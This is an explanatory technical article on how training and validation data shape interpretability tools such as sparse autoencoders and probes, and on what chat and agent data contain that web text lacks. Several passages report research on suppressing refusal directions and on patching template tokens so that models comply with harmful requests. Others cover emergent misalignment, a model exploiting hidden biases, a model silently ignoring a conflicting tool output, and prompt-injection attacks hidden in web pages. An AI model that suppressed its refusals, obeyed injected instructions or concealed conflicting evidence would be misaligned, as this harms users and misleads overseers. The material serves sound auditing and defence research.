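# Building deployment-representative data for training and validating interpretability tools

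## What interpretability tools learn from, and how their accuracy is scored

Interpretability research tries to explain what a neural network computes between its input and its output. Most tools now used to study large language models are themselves machine-learning models. Researchers run the language model on a body of text, record its internal state, and train the tool on the recordings. The text has mostly come from the web or from pretraining corpora.

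Developers deploy finished models in conversations and in agent runs, where the model calls software and reads the output. Auditors want to use interpretability tools in these settings, for instance to check whether a model suspects it is being tested, or to flag a user who wants help breaking into a network. Deployment-representative data is text whose makeup matches real use closely enough that a tool is about as accurate in deployment as it is on that text. How close the match must be depends on how the tools use data and what their scores average over.

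### Tokens, activations and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. It turns each token into a vector (768 numbers in GPT-2 Small, 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention sublayer, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP sublayer, which transforms each token's vector separately. Both sublayers add their output to a running vector at each token, called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream into a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary, then converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

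An activation is the vector that the model computes at one layer for one token. It depends on that token and all the tokens before it, so the word "error" produces different activations in a newspaper article and in the output of a failed program. The text corpus chosen for an interpretability tool therefore determines which activations the tool is given.

### Sparse autoencoders

Reading an activation number by number tells a person little. One explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) review in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*: a network represents more concepts than its vectors have dimensions, by giving each concept a direction and using only a few directions at a time. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that tries to recover those directions. For an activation x it computes

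```
f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)        (encode)
x̂    = W_dec f(x) + b_dec        (decode)
```

The encoder produces one number per latent. The function σ sets most of these numbers to zero, and the rest are the latents' activation strengths. The decoder multiplies each strength by that latent's direction, a column of W_dec, and adds up the results to get the reconstruction x̂. The columns form the dictionary. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) released SAEs for Google's open Gemma 3 models. Their dictionaries have about 16,000 to a million latents, and they aim for 10 to 150 to be active on a given token.

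Training lowers a loss with two terms:

```
L(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · S(f(x))
```

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, and the second is a sparsity penalty. S counts the active latents (the L0 norm) or, in earlier designs, adds up their strengths (the L1 norm), and λ sets how much reconstruction accuracy the SAE gives up for sparsity. The L1 penalty also makes the SAE underestimate the strengths of latents, an effect that *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) calls shrinkage. In its example, a single latent has a true value of 1 and λ = 1. The loss is then (1 − f)² + f, which is smallest at f = 1/2, so the SAE reconstructs only half of the true value.

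Training minimizes the average of L(x) over the training activations. A direction enters the dictionary only if it lowers that average, and a direction for a concept that rarely occurs in the training text can lower it very little. Sharkey and colleagues note that the latents an SAE finds depend on its dataset. They count this against the method, which researchers had hoped would identify a network's fundamental units of computation.

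### Transcoders, probes and activation verbalizers

A transcoder has the same encoder, decoder and dictionary structure as an SAE, but it predicts an MLP sublayer's output from the sublayer's input. Its latents therefore describe a step of computation, while an SAE's latents describe a state. This makes transcoders convenient for tracing how one latent influences another across layers.

A probe is a small classifier that reads activations to detect one property, such as whether a prompt asks for help with a cyberattack. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe the simplest kind, which multiplies each token's activation by a learned weight vector, averages the results over the prompt, and raises a flag if the average crosses a threshold. Unlike an SAE, a probe needs training examples labeled as harmful or harmless. In *Monitoring Activations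 for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026), another language model assigns the labels. This labeling step also shapes the data, because stretches of text that the model leaves unlabeled are excluded from both the training loss and the evaluation.

An activation verbalizer is a language model that takes an activation as input and describes it in words. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua et al., 2025) trains one largely on questions whose answers follow from the text that produced the activation, such as whether a review is positive. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) pairs the verbalizer with a second model that must rebuild the activation from the description alone, and trains both to reduce the difference between the rebuilt activation and the original.

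### The scores

Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches the computation that the model performs. Researchers estimate it by reconstruction, comparing x̂ with x, or by intervention, changing something inside the model and watching its output. Either way they average over some set of inputs, the reference distribution. Writing D for that distribution and E_D for an average over it, the scores for dictionaries are:

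```
FVU(D)             = E_D ‖x − x̂‖² / E_D ‖x − μ_D‖²
ΔCE(D)             = E_D [CE(x̂) − CE(x)]
loss recovered (D) = E_D [CE(0) − CE(x̂)] / E_D [CE(0) − CE(x)]
nComp(D)           = E_D [(ℓ_full − ℓ_cut) / |ℓ_full − ℓ_none|]
```

The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) divides the reconstruction error by the error from always guessing μ_D, the mean activation over D. One minus FVU is the explained variance. Definitions vary, so figures from different papers may not be comparable. *Llama Scope* (2024), a suite of SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B, divides by the squared length of the activation without subtracting the mean, which generally gives a higher explained variance. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do subtract the mean, and their verbalizers reach an explained variance of 0.6 to 0.8.

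Cross-entropy (CE) is the language model's loss at predicting the next token. *Beyond Redundancy* (2025) describes measuring it in three passes through the model: one with the original activations, one with the SAE's reconstructions substituted at the chosen layer, and one with that layer's activations set to zero. ΔCE is the increase in cross-entropy from the first pass to the second. Loss recovered is the percentage of the increase caused by zeroing that the SAE's reconstructions avoid, so an SAE that always outputs zeros scores 0% and a perfect one scores 100%.

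Normalized comprehensiveness (nComp) tests whether the latents that a tool ranks highest account for the output. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, measure the logit of a target token under the full reconstruction (ℓ_full), after removing the top 32 latents (ℓ_cut), and after removing all latents (ℓ_none). nComp is (ℓ_full − ℓ_cut)/(ℓ_full − ℓ_none), so logits of 12, 5 and 4 give 7/8. The value can exceed 1 because removing only the top latents sometimes lowers the logit more than removing all of them does.

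All three logits in nComp come from the tool's reconstruction, not the model's original activation, so a tool can score higher on nComp while reconstructing the model less well. In one of Lim and colleagues' comparisons on GPT-2 Small, retraining an SAE on newer web text raised nComp from 0.796 to 0.856 but roughly doubled the cross-entropy change, from 0.0185 to 0.0375. Evaluations should therefore report both scores.

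### A worked example

Take a toy model whose activations have three numbers each, and an SAE with two latents, one along the first coordinate and one along the second. An L1 penalty with λ = 2 makes it reconstruct a true value of 4 as 3. Suppose web text consists of four equally common tokens with activations (4,0,0), (0,4,0), (4,4,0) and (0,0,0). The squared errors are 1, 1, 2 and 0, which average to 1. The mean activation is (2,2,0), and every token lies at squared distance 8 from it. FVU is therefore 1/8 and explained variance 87.5%. (Dividing by average squared length, which is 16, would give 93.75%.)

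In conversations, suppose the last two tokens have an extra 2 in the third coordinate, which might mark text that the model wrote. The SAE has no latent for this addition, so the squared errors become 1, 1, 6 and 4, which average 3. The squared distance from the new mean is 9. The table adds invented cross-entropies for both kinds of text.

| | Web text | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 1 | 3 |
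| Variance around the mean | 8 | 9 |
| Explained variance | 87.5% | 66.7% |
| Cross-entropy, original | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Cross-entropy, reconstruction spliced in | 3.2 | 2.6 |
| Cross-entropy, activations zeroed | 11.0 | 12.0 |
| Rise in cross-entropy | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Loss recovered | 97.5% | 94.0% |

Both columns use the same SAE with the same weights. Its damage to the model's predictions has tripled, but loss recovered has dropped by only 3.5 points, because the score compares that damage with the much larger damage from zeroing a whole layer. A score in the high nineties is therefore weaker evidence than it sounds. Sharkey and colleagues cite a stricter measure from *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), which found that GPT-4, with reconstructions from a 16-million-latent SAE spliced in, predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute.

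Measurements on real models show the same dependence on data, though less consistently. Lim and colleagues trained a transcoder for GPT-2 Small on OpenWebText, a corpus of web pages, and scored it without retraining on other text. The cross-entropy change was 0.028 on newer web pages, 0.020 on financial filings and 0.047 on prompts that induce hallucinations. nComp was 1.011 on held-out OpenWebText and 1.025 on the filings, but 0.737 on the hallucination prompts. For Pythia-1.4B, a larger open model, nComp was instead lowest on held-out training text, at 0.746, and higher on all three shifted sets, at 1.091, 0.828 and 1.021.

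Unfamiliar data does not always lower a score, and nobody could have predicted the direction of the change from the datasets' names. Part of the change in nComp probably comes from the prompts themselves, since on some text the model's output may depend on a few strong latents regardless of the tool's quality. It is therefore risky to attribute a difference in scores between two distributions entirely to faithfulness.

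Better scores do not guarantee a more useful tool. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) compared over 200 sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in *SAEBench* and found that gains on the standard measures of sparsity and reconstruction did not reliably carry over to practical tasks. They consider a good trade-off between the two necessary but not sufficient.

### Two jobs for data

Training data determines which directions end up in a dictionary, or where a probe's decision boundary lies. The published score is an average over the validation data. Researchers choose the two datasets separately, but much of the literature uses similar text for both. In *Aligned Training*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) train SAEs on The Pile, a common pretraining corpus, and score them on OpenWebText. *Llama Scope* reports scores on 50 million held-out tokens from the same distribution as its training data. Testing on such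 held-out text can show whether an SAE has merely memorized its examples, but not how well it does on other kinds of text.

Adding conversations only to the training set may improve the tool, but the team will have no evidence of the improvement. If the team adds them only to the validation set, it will measure accuracy correctly, but the tool's dictionary will still lack the directions it would have learned from them. Training data can matter a good deal. Sharkey and colleagues report a comparison in which splicing in SAE reconstructions reduced GPT-2 Small's performance by 10% when the SAE had trained on data from the task at hand, and by 40% when it had trained on the full distribution.

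Kramár and colleagues separate training, threshold selection and testing more strictly than most. They train probes on short prompts and multi-turn conversations, choose the flagging threshold on a separate set of short prompts, and test on further material that includes long prompts, known jailbreaks and automated attacks, none of which were in the training data. No prompt appears in more than one of the three sets. Their scores are error rates, which are also expectations. The false positive rate is averaged over harmless inputs, including some user traffic stripped of personal information, and the false negative rate is averaged over attacks. Changing the mix of harmless inputs can therefore change the false positive rate even if the probe stays the same.

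### What deployment contains that web text lacks

The deployment distribution is the set of inputs a model receives and outputs it produces in real use, in a stated product over a stated period. Some of this data resembles web text, since people paste articles into chatbots and agents read web pages, but much of it has no close counterpart on the web. User turns are requests addressed to the model, often short and full of references to earlier turns, and the software adds formatting that marks who is speaking. The model writes the replies, and each sentence it writes becomes part of its input, so a new version of the model changes the distribution even if users make the same requests.

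Agent runs add tool calls, in which the model writes structured commands for other software to execute, and tool outputs such as file listings, search results, logs and error messages. A long run can fill a context of 100,000 tokens or more. McDougall and colleagues compute their main reconstruction scores for Gemma Scope 2 on 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens each, and the core measurements in *SAEBench* use sequences of 128 tokens. In a run of 100,000 tokens, about 99% of the tokens are further from the start than any token used in the Gemma Scope 2 average.

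## What a dictionary trained on web text misses in conversations

A dictionary has a fixed number of latents, and so far no dictionary has had one for every concept that a large model represents. Whether a concept gets a latent depends largely on how often it occurs in the dictionary's training text. Some things that matter in conversations, such as a user asking for help with a crime, are rare on web pages, so a dictionary trained on web pages may have no latent for them.

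### Why rare concepts go without a latent

Suppose a concept adds a component of size a to the activation, in a direction that no existing latent covers. Without a latent for it, the SAE's squared error goes up by a² each time the concept occurs. With a latent, the SAE pays the L1 penalty and a smaller error, because shrinkage lowers the latent's strength from a to a − λ/2 (assuming a is larger than λ/2):

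```
loss without a latent       a²
loss with a latent          (λ/2)² + λ(a − λ/2) = λa − λ²/4
saving per occurrence       a² − λa + λ²/4 = (a − λ/2)²
average saving per token    p · (a − λ/2)²
```

Here p is the fraction of tokens on which the concept occurs. If concepts are roughly independent, the loss is lowest when the latents go to the concepts with the largest average savings. A new concept then gets a latent only if its average savings are larger than those of the least useful latent already in the dictionary.

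In the toy model from the previous section, λ was 2 and half of the conversation tokens had an extra 2 in the third coordinate. A latent for that coordinate would reduce the training loss by (2 − 1)² × ½ = 0.5 per token. The first coordinate has a value of 4 on half of the tokens, so its latent reduces the loss by (4 − 1)² × ½ = 4.5, as does the second coordinate's latent. An SAE with only two latents, each along one coordinate, will therefore not add the third coordinate when it is retrained on conversations. It needs a third latent as well as the new data.

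In a real dictionary the frequencies differ far more. For example, a concept might occur once in 10 million web tokens but once in 10,000 chat tokens (invented figures). In 400 million training tokens it would appear 40 times in web text and 40,000 times in conversations, so its latent would reduce the total training loss 1,000 times as much when the SAE trains on conversations. A stronger component can make up for this rarity in web text, but it would have to be about 32 times as strong, because the reduction grows roughly with the square of the component's strength. Forty examples are also very few for learning a direction, and it would take 400 billion tokens of web text to supply 40,000.

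In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) measured how a concept's frequency affects whether a dictionary includes it. They trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's production models, and looked for latents that matched individual chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 concepts in each group. Elements mentioned often in the training text almost always had a latent, but rarely mentioned ones did not. A concept had an even chance of having its own latent if it occurred slightly less than once per N tokens, where N is the number of live latents, meaning those that fired at least once in a sample of 10 million tokens. The largest SAE had only about 12 million live latents, so a concept had an even chance if it occurred slightly less than once per 12 million tokens.

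Templeton and colleagues speculate that the rule results from Zipf's law. In many collections, the nth most common item is about 1/n as common as the first, so the rarest concept in a dictionary of the N most common has a frequency proportional to 1/N. For a dictionary of 32,768 latents, the rule puts the cutoff near one in 33,000 tokens. The concept in the example is about 300 times too rare on the web to get a latent, but in conversations it is about three times as common as the cutoff requires. This estimate is rough because the rule comes from a single model and from dictionaries at least 32 times larger.

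An SAE can sometimes represent a concept that has no latent of its own by combining other latents. For example, it can represent New York City by activating latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state". Reconstruction may suffer little, but an auditor searching for a single latent for the city will not find one. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, for instance, but "Scaling Monosemanticity" found latents for only about 60% of them in its largest SAE.

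The study's SAEs were trained on nearly the same mixture of text as the model, so the missing latents could reflect what was rare in the model's training data, the SAEs' training data, or both. This confound matters because changing the SAEs' data can fix only the gaps that come from the SAEs' training.

### Refusals in a small chat model

A 2024 experiment separated the two by keeping the model fixed and changing only the SAE's training text. The researchers trained two SAEs on Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, an open chat model with half a billion parameters. One used 400 million tokens of The Pile, and the other used 400 million tokens of LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Both SAEs had 32,768 latents, read the residual stream at the middle layer, and used the same training settings. The researchers also put the Pile documents into Qwen's chat format, as if each were a user's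 instruction, so both training sets had the formatting but differed in content.

They then tested both SAEs on both kinds of text:

| SAE trained on | Tested on | Active latents per token | Explained variance | Rise in cross-entropy | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | Conversations | 57 | 81.2% | 0.390 | 96.2% |
| The Pile | Conversations | 75 | 75.4% | 0.502 | 95.1% |
| The Pile | The Pile | 63 | 80.8% | 0.280 | 97.1% |
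| Conversations | The Pile | 71 | 74.2% | 0.616 | 93.7% |

On conversations, the Pile SAE used about a third more latents per token than the conversation SAE and still reconstructed the activations less well. The conversation SAE had a larger problem on the Pile, where it degraded the model's predictions more than twice as much as the Pile SAE did. Replacing web text with conversations therefore makes the SAE better on conversations but worse on web text.

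These averages come from 20 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or about 41,000 tokens in all. A concept that occurs once in 10,000 tokens would appear about four times, too few to move the average noticeably. The researchers therefore had to test for a particular concept directly, and they chose refusal. In many chat models, a single direction in the residual stream largely controls whether the model refuses. The researchers computed this direction from 64 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions. They took the activations at each instruction's last token, averaged them separately for the harmful and harmless instructions, and subtracted one average from the other. They then passed the same activations through each SAE and measured how much of the direction remained in its output.

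The conversation SAE reproduced the direction more closely, and with far fewer latents. When the researchers fitted the best combination of each SAE's most relevant latents, they needed more than 32 from the Pile SAE to beat one from the conversation SAE. The two SAEs' loss recovered on conversations had differed by about one percentage point.

Individual latents from the two SAEs also affected behavior differently. For each SAE, the researchers took the latent closest to the refusal direction and removed that latent's direction from the model while the model responded to 100 harmful instructions. Removing the conversation SAE's latent suppressed refusals better than removing the Pile SAE's latent, and slightly better than removing the refusal direction itself. The Pile SAE's latent often fired on words such as "bomb" and "terrorists", while the most relevant latents in the conversation SAE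 fired mostly on the control tokens that follow a harmful request. Consistent with the capacity argument, the researchers suggest that the Pile SAE learned the broader concept of harm because text about harm is common in The Pile but harmful instructions are rare.

They also repeated the training on the base model, the version of Qwen before chat training. An SAE trained on the base model's activations on conversations reproduced the chat model's refusal direction better than an SAE trained on the chat model's activations on The Pile. For this concept, the choice of text mattered more than the choice of checkpoint, which fits the same team's earlier finding that SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models. The result also partly answers the question Templeton and colleagues left open, since it shows that the SAE's own training data can determine whether a concept gets a usable latent.

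The researchers called the work an interim report and acknowledged its limits. They studied one very small model, one SAE design and one concept, and trained one SAE per dataset. They did not test whether a much wider SAE trained on The Pile would have found the missing latent. If the capacity argument is right, a wide enough one should.

### How much dictionaries differ by chance

Training one SAE per dataset is a problem because two SAEs can differ a good deal even when their data is identical. Training starts from random weights, which are determined by a number called the seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the seed. They paired each latent in one SAE with a latent in the other to maximize overall similarity, and counted a pair as shared if its encoder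 and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 30% of latents were shared for an SAE with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, and 42% for one with 32,768 latents on the much smaller Pythia 160M. With nine seeds on Pythia, about 35% of the latents still appeared in only one SAE.

Some unshared latents have clear meanings. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its closest match in the other SAE fired on fragments of longer words. So if a web-trained SAE lacks a latent that a chat-trained SAE has, the random seed alone might explain why. Paulo and Belrose found more variation between seeds in TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the strongest latents on each token, than in SAEs with an L1 penalty, the kind used in the refusal experiment. Variation also increased with dictionary width and decreased with longer training.

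*SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching*, a blog post by an independent author, compares the effects of changing the seed and changing the training dataset on GPT-2 Small, using dictionaries of 12,288 latents. About 55% of latents had a match when only the seed changed, compared with 6% to 29% when the dataset changed. The highest figure for a dataset change was for The Pile against RedPajama, two large corpora made mostly of web text, and the lowest was for RedPajama against TinyStories, a set of synthetic children's stories. Even between the two similar corpora, the match rate was about 25 percentage points lower than when only the seed changed. None of the datasets consisted of conversations, and the author used a looser matching rule than Paulo and Belrose did, which probably makes all the match rates somewhat too high.

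Matching latents one by one may also exaggerate the differences. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev et al., 2026) trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 that differed only in the seed. On average, a latent had about a 75% chance of reappearing in another SAE. The latents that almost never reappeared fired less often than the stable ones (on 0.18% of tokens, against 0.44%), and many responded to surface details such as punctuation or word fragments. Disabling them changed explained variance little, even though the experiment disabled four times as many unstable latents as stable ones to allow for the difference in frequency. As a group, the unstable latents covered much the same region of activation space in every SAE, so much of the variation between seeds seems to come from SAEs dividing up that region in different ways.

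This favors comparing datasets as the refusal experiment did, by measuring how well a few latents reproduce a known direction rather than whether two dictionaries contain the same latents. The result is also more credible because two SAEs trained on conversations, one on the chat model and one on the base model, both outperformed the chat model's Pile SAE. But refusal is rare in The Pile, and rare concepts tend to have the least stable latents, so the Pile SAE may have done worse only because of its seed. Researchers could rule this out by training several seeds on each dataset and checking that the difference between datasets exceeds the spread between seeds.

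According to *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the usual scores, reconstruction and downstream performance, level off with much less data than large SAE projects now use, but the latents keep becoming more reproducible across training runs as the data grows. A team that stops training when reconstruction levels off may therefore end up with latents that another run would not reproduce.

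### Evidence from larger models

In a 2025 update from Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested the effect of chat data on Gemma 2 9B, a model 18 times the size of the Qwen model. Their existing SAEs for the chat version had been trained on pretraining text formatted as user prompts, without model replies. The team trained new SAEs on conversations alone and continued training the old ones on conversations. They judged each SAE by how well its best single latent detected harmful intent in prompts, including prompts with jailbreaks absent from the training set.

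Both kinds of chat training helped by about the same amount, which agrees with the refusal experiment. Neither matched a linear probe on the original activations, which separated harmful from harmless prompts almost perfectly. Conversation data closed only about half of the gap. The team separately trained probes on the SAEs' full reconstructions to see how much information about harmful intent the SAEs preserved. On unfamiliar prompts, these probes trailed a probe on the original activations by 0.048 with the old SAE and by 0.039 with the chat-trained one. The old SAE had therefore already kept most of the information, and chat data seems mainly to have gathered it into fewer latents.

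One result fits the frequency argument less well. The team added the harmful prompts from their own probing task to the SAE's training mixture, repeating them many times in some runs. If frequency alone determined which concepts get a latent, this should have produced a better latent for harmful intent, but it made no significant difference. The measurements may have been too noisy to show one. Or, as Smith and colleagues suggest, the model may have no single concept of harmful intent, only a mixture of many simpler ones. In that case, even an ideal dictionary would spread it over several latents, however often it appeared in the data.

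Dictionaries trained on base models can also yield refusal latents in larger chat models. Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, used published SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. In each layer, they took the ten latents closest to the refusal direction and estimated how much each affected the model's first word of refusal. They then kept the 20 with the largest effects across all layers. Reversing the activations of these latents made the models comply with harmful requests. The Llama SAEs have about 32,000 latents per layer, as many as those in the Qwen experiment, so a narrow dictionary can still capture refusal.

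Still, Yeo and colleagues needed 20 latents, chosen separately for each prompt, and used an already known refusal direction to narrow the search. Someone looking for an unfamiliar behavior would have no such direction. Yeo and colleagues' result is compatible with the Qwen result if a web-trained dictionary tends to contain the pieces of a chat concept but not a single latent for the whole.

### A web-trained dictionary that explained chat behavior

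The most impressive success for a dictionary trained on pretraining text comes from OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025). When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to give bad advice in one narrow area, such as car maintenance, it also began to give malicious answers to unrelated questions. To find out why, they trained an SAE on the base version of GPT-4o, using only documents from the pretraining distribution, and applied it to conversations with the chat model before and after the fine-tuning.

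The researchers measured which latents became more active on 44 test prompts after fine-tuning, and kept 1,000 candidates out of 2.1 million. They then added each candidate's direction to the model's activations and checked whether the answers became malicious. Ten latents had strong effects, and the strongest was one they called the "toxic persona" latent. In web text it fires mostly on quotations from morally questionable characters, and in chats it fires on jailbreaks that ask the model to play a role. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and subtracting it suppressed the misbehavior in the fine-tuned models.

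The change in the latent's activation also separated every misaligned model in the main comparison from every aligned one. In a further experiment that varied the share of bad examples in the fine-tuning data, the latent became more active when only 5% of the examples were bad, while the model still scored 0% on the misalignment test. A dictionary that had never trained on a conversation therefore detected the problem before tests of the model's answers did.

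The capacity argument can account for much of this success. The SAE had 64 times as many latents as the ones in the Qwen experiment and was trained on 340 times as many tokens, 136 billion in all. The concept it needed to represent is also common in web text, since novels, forums and news reports contain many unpleasant characters. Wang and colleagues chose pretraining data because they hypothesized that the representations behind such broad changes in behavior form during pretraining. The invented concept from earlier, at one in 10 million web tokens, would have appeared 13,600 times in their training data. By the rule from Claude 3 Sonnet, it would still be about five times too rare to get its own latent.

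The team also describe their case as relatively easy. They already knew what the misbehavior was, and a grading model could detect it reliably. The fine-tuning was brief, so the model's representations had changed little overall, and the change they were looking for was probably among the largest. They did not train a second dictionary of the same size on conversations, so it is unclear how many relevant latents the web-trained one lacked.

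## Template, role and tool-call tokens

Conversations also contain tokens that web pages almost never do. A chat model receives a whole conversation as one sequence, so software adds markers that separate the turns and identify who wrote each one. These template tokens aren't part of any message's text, but much of the information that determines whether a model refuses a request seems to pass through them.

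### One exchange as the model receives it

Suppose a user asks an assistant with access to a weather service, "Do I need an umbrella in Oslo today?" (This invented example uses markers loosely based on those of Llama 3.1.) The chat template, a set of formatting rules supplied with the model, first adds a marker for the start of the text. The system turn comes next and contains the developer's description of the weather tool and its inputs. It begins with a four-token header: an opening marker, the word "system", a closing marker, and a blank line. Another marker ends the turn. The template wraps the user's question in the same way, with "user" in place of "system".

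The template then adds a header with the word "assistant", and the model starts to write. It produces a marker that opens a tool call, the structured text `{"name": "get_weather", "arguments": {"city": "Oslo"}}`, a marker that closes the call, and the end-of-turn marker. The software pauses the model, sends the request to the weather service, and adds the result, `{"temp_c": 4, "rain_mm": 6.2}`, as a turn with the role word "tool". After one more assistant header, the model tells the user to take an umbrella.

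| Part of the sequence | Written by | Tokens (rough) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markers, role words and blank lines | Software and model | 28 | 19% |
| Tool description | Developer | 60 | 40% |
| Question | User | 9 | 6% |
| Tool call | Model | 18 | 12% |
| Tool output | Weather service | 18 | 12% |
| Reply | Model | 17 | 11% |

Role words are ordinary words, but *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) counts them as template tokens because they help structure the chat. In most conversations, the template's share is much smaller than 19%. With five template tokens per 250-token turn, it is 2%.

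### Why activations at these positions differ

Developers usually introduce the markers after pretraining, so they appear rarely or never in the base model's training data. Structured text like the weather request is common on the web, in code and documentation, but in an agent run the model writes it itself. The model must choose a tool before writing the tool's name, so the activation just before the name should contain information about that choice.

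Template tokens are the same in every conversation, and some of their activations are too. An activation depends only on the text up to that point, so the first 70 of the example's 150 tokens, which come before the user's first word, have the same activations in every conversation that uses the same system prompt. The template tokens after the question have activations that vary with the user's request, even though their text stays the same.

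The model also computes the first word of its reply at the last token of the assistant header, so anything that affects this word must reach that position. The rest of the header is fixed, so the model has little to predict there. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) argues that chat training usually does not score the model's predictions of user messages, so the activations on those messages can specialize in understanding the text. The same may be true of headers, since the software writes them.

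### Safety-relevant information at template positions

In the refusal experiment on Qwen, the conversation SAE's most relevant latents fired on control tokens, partly because the researchers compared activations only at the last position of the prompt.

Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, tested more directly whether models rely on these positions. They gave six chat models from the Gemma, Llama and Mistral families pairs of harmful and harmless instructions of equal length. They looked at the attention heads, the parts of an attention sublayer that each move information separately. On harmful instructions, the heads tended to shift their attention from the instruction to the template tokens after it. For example, one head in Llama-3-8B-Instruct attended to the word "tea" when the request was harmless and to the role word "assistant" when it was harmful.

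Attention does not prove that the model uses the information, so the team also intervened. While a model processed a harmful instruction, they replaced the values its attention heads read at the template positions with those from a harmless instruction, and used a probe to estimate whether the model would comply. Replacing the values for a few important heads changed the estimate substantially. In most of the models, the same replacement at the instruction positions changed it much less, even with many heads. When the team kept replacing the template values while the models wrote their replies, the models complied with harmful requests about as often as under specialized jailbreaks, and sometimes more often.

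The experiment shows where the model gets the information for its first word, but not where it first encodes harm. By the time the instruction's values are changed, the template tokens may already hold the relevant information from it. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly et al., 2026) cites evidence that models may encode harm earlier, at the last token of the user's message. This representation also appears outside the template tokens. Leong and colleagues found that harm probes built at template positions in Llama-3-8B-Instruct's middle layers still worked fairly well on the first 50 tokens of the reply. A dictionary could therefore learn some of the relevant directions from replies alone.

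Template tokens can make harm easier to detect from a model's activations, even in the middle of a reply. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) inserted an assistant header every 25 tokens into harmful and harmless replies, then trained probes on the activations at the header. Across several model families, these probes classified more than 99.5% of validation examples correctly and consistently did better than probes on the last token the model had written. Probes often worked best on the role word, and worked much worse on an ordinary newline. The training and validation examples came from the same collections, but the probes also stopped nearly all harmful replies in four other datasets.

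However, before the model began its reply, harmful and harmless conversations overlapped even at the header. Part of the data came from a jailbreak collection, which may explain the overlap. Leong and colleagues found that successful jailbreaks weakened the signal of harm at every template position they examined. A tool that reads only the header before the reply may therefore miss successful jailbreaks, which are the attacks that matter most.

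The best token position for reading or changing activations also varies. Joad and colleagues computed refusal directions for 11 categories, from hate speech to questions too vague to answer. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, they added a refusal direction at the second-to-last position of the prompt, but found the best direction for removing refusals at the end-of-turn marker, three tokens earlier. The directions for different categories typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, so an SAE that reproduces the direction for harmful requests may miss part of the direction for vague questions.

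The evidence extends beyond refusal. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues audited a model that they knew had a hidden goal, the Assistant token was where descriptions of its activations most often mentioned the biases it was exploiting. Punctuation can also carry important information. In another of their experiments, the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, but the user asked for an odd one. The bracket that closed the formula's tag strongly encoded the reward, and changing the activation at that token made Claude Opus 4.6 more likely to give an odd number.

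Tool calls and outputs are full of such punctuation, but there is less evidence about them. In one test, a calculation tool returned 492 when the right answer was 491, and Claude reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues traced the answer with SAE latents. A latent for "ends in 92" was active on the tool output, but a latent for "ends in 91", from an answer the model had computed before calling the tool, had more influence. A dictionary that reconstructed tool outputs badly might have missed the "ends in 92" latent.

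### Who the model represents as speaking

Ye and colleagues used probes to test whether role markers determine how a model represents a passage. If they did, researchers could produce any role they wanted by changing the markers. The team wrapped identical web passages in the tags for five roles (system, user, reasoning, assistant reply and tool output) and trained probes to identify the role from a token's activation. Because the passages were the same for every role, the probes could learn only the effect of the tags.

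The researchers then applied the probes to a short conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. The probes gave the reasoning role an average probability of 85% on the model's reasoning. The figure was 83% after the researchers removed all the tags, and 85% when they put the entire conversation in user tags. They also put user messages from 200 real conversations inside tool-output tags. In four models, the probes still gave the user role an average probability of 76% to 88%, and the tool role less than 20%. The way a passage is written therefore seems to affect the assigned role more than its tags do when the two conflict.

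This result is compatible with the findings about refusal. Ye and colleagues calculated the gardening scores only from the text between the tags, while Leong and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues took their measurements at the template tokens. A model can collect information about the surrounding text at the markers even if the markers have little effect on how it represents that text.

In tool outputs, the difference between a token's tag and how the model represents it matters in practice. Ye and colleagues ran 1,000 simulated attacks in which a web page contained a hidden instruction for an agent. The attack succeeded 2% of the time when the agent represented the instruction least like user text, and 70% of the time when the agent represented it most like user text. Evaluators who sort tokens only by their tags would group these instructions with weather readings and file listings, although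 the model represents them differently.

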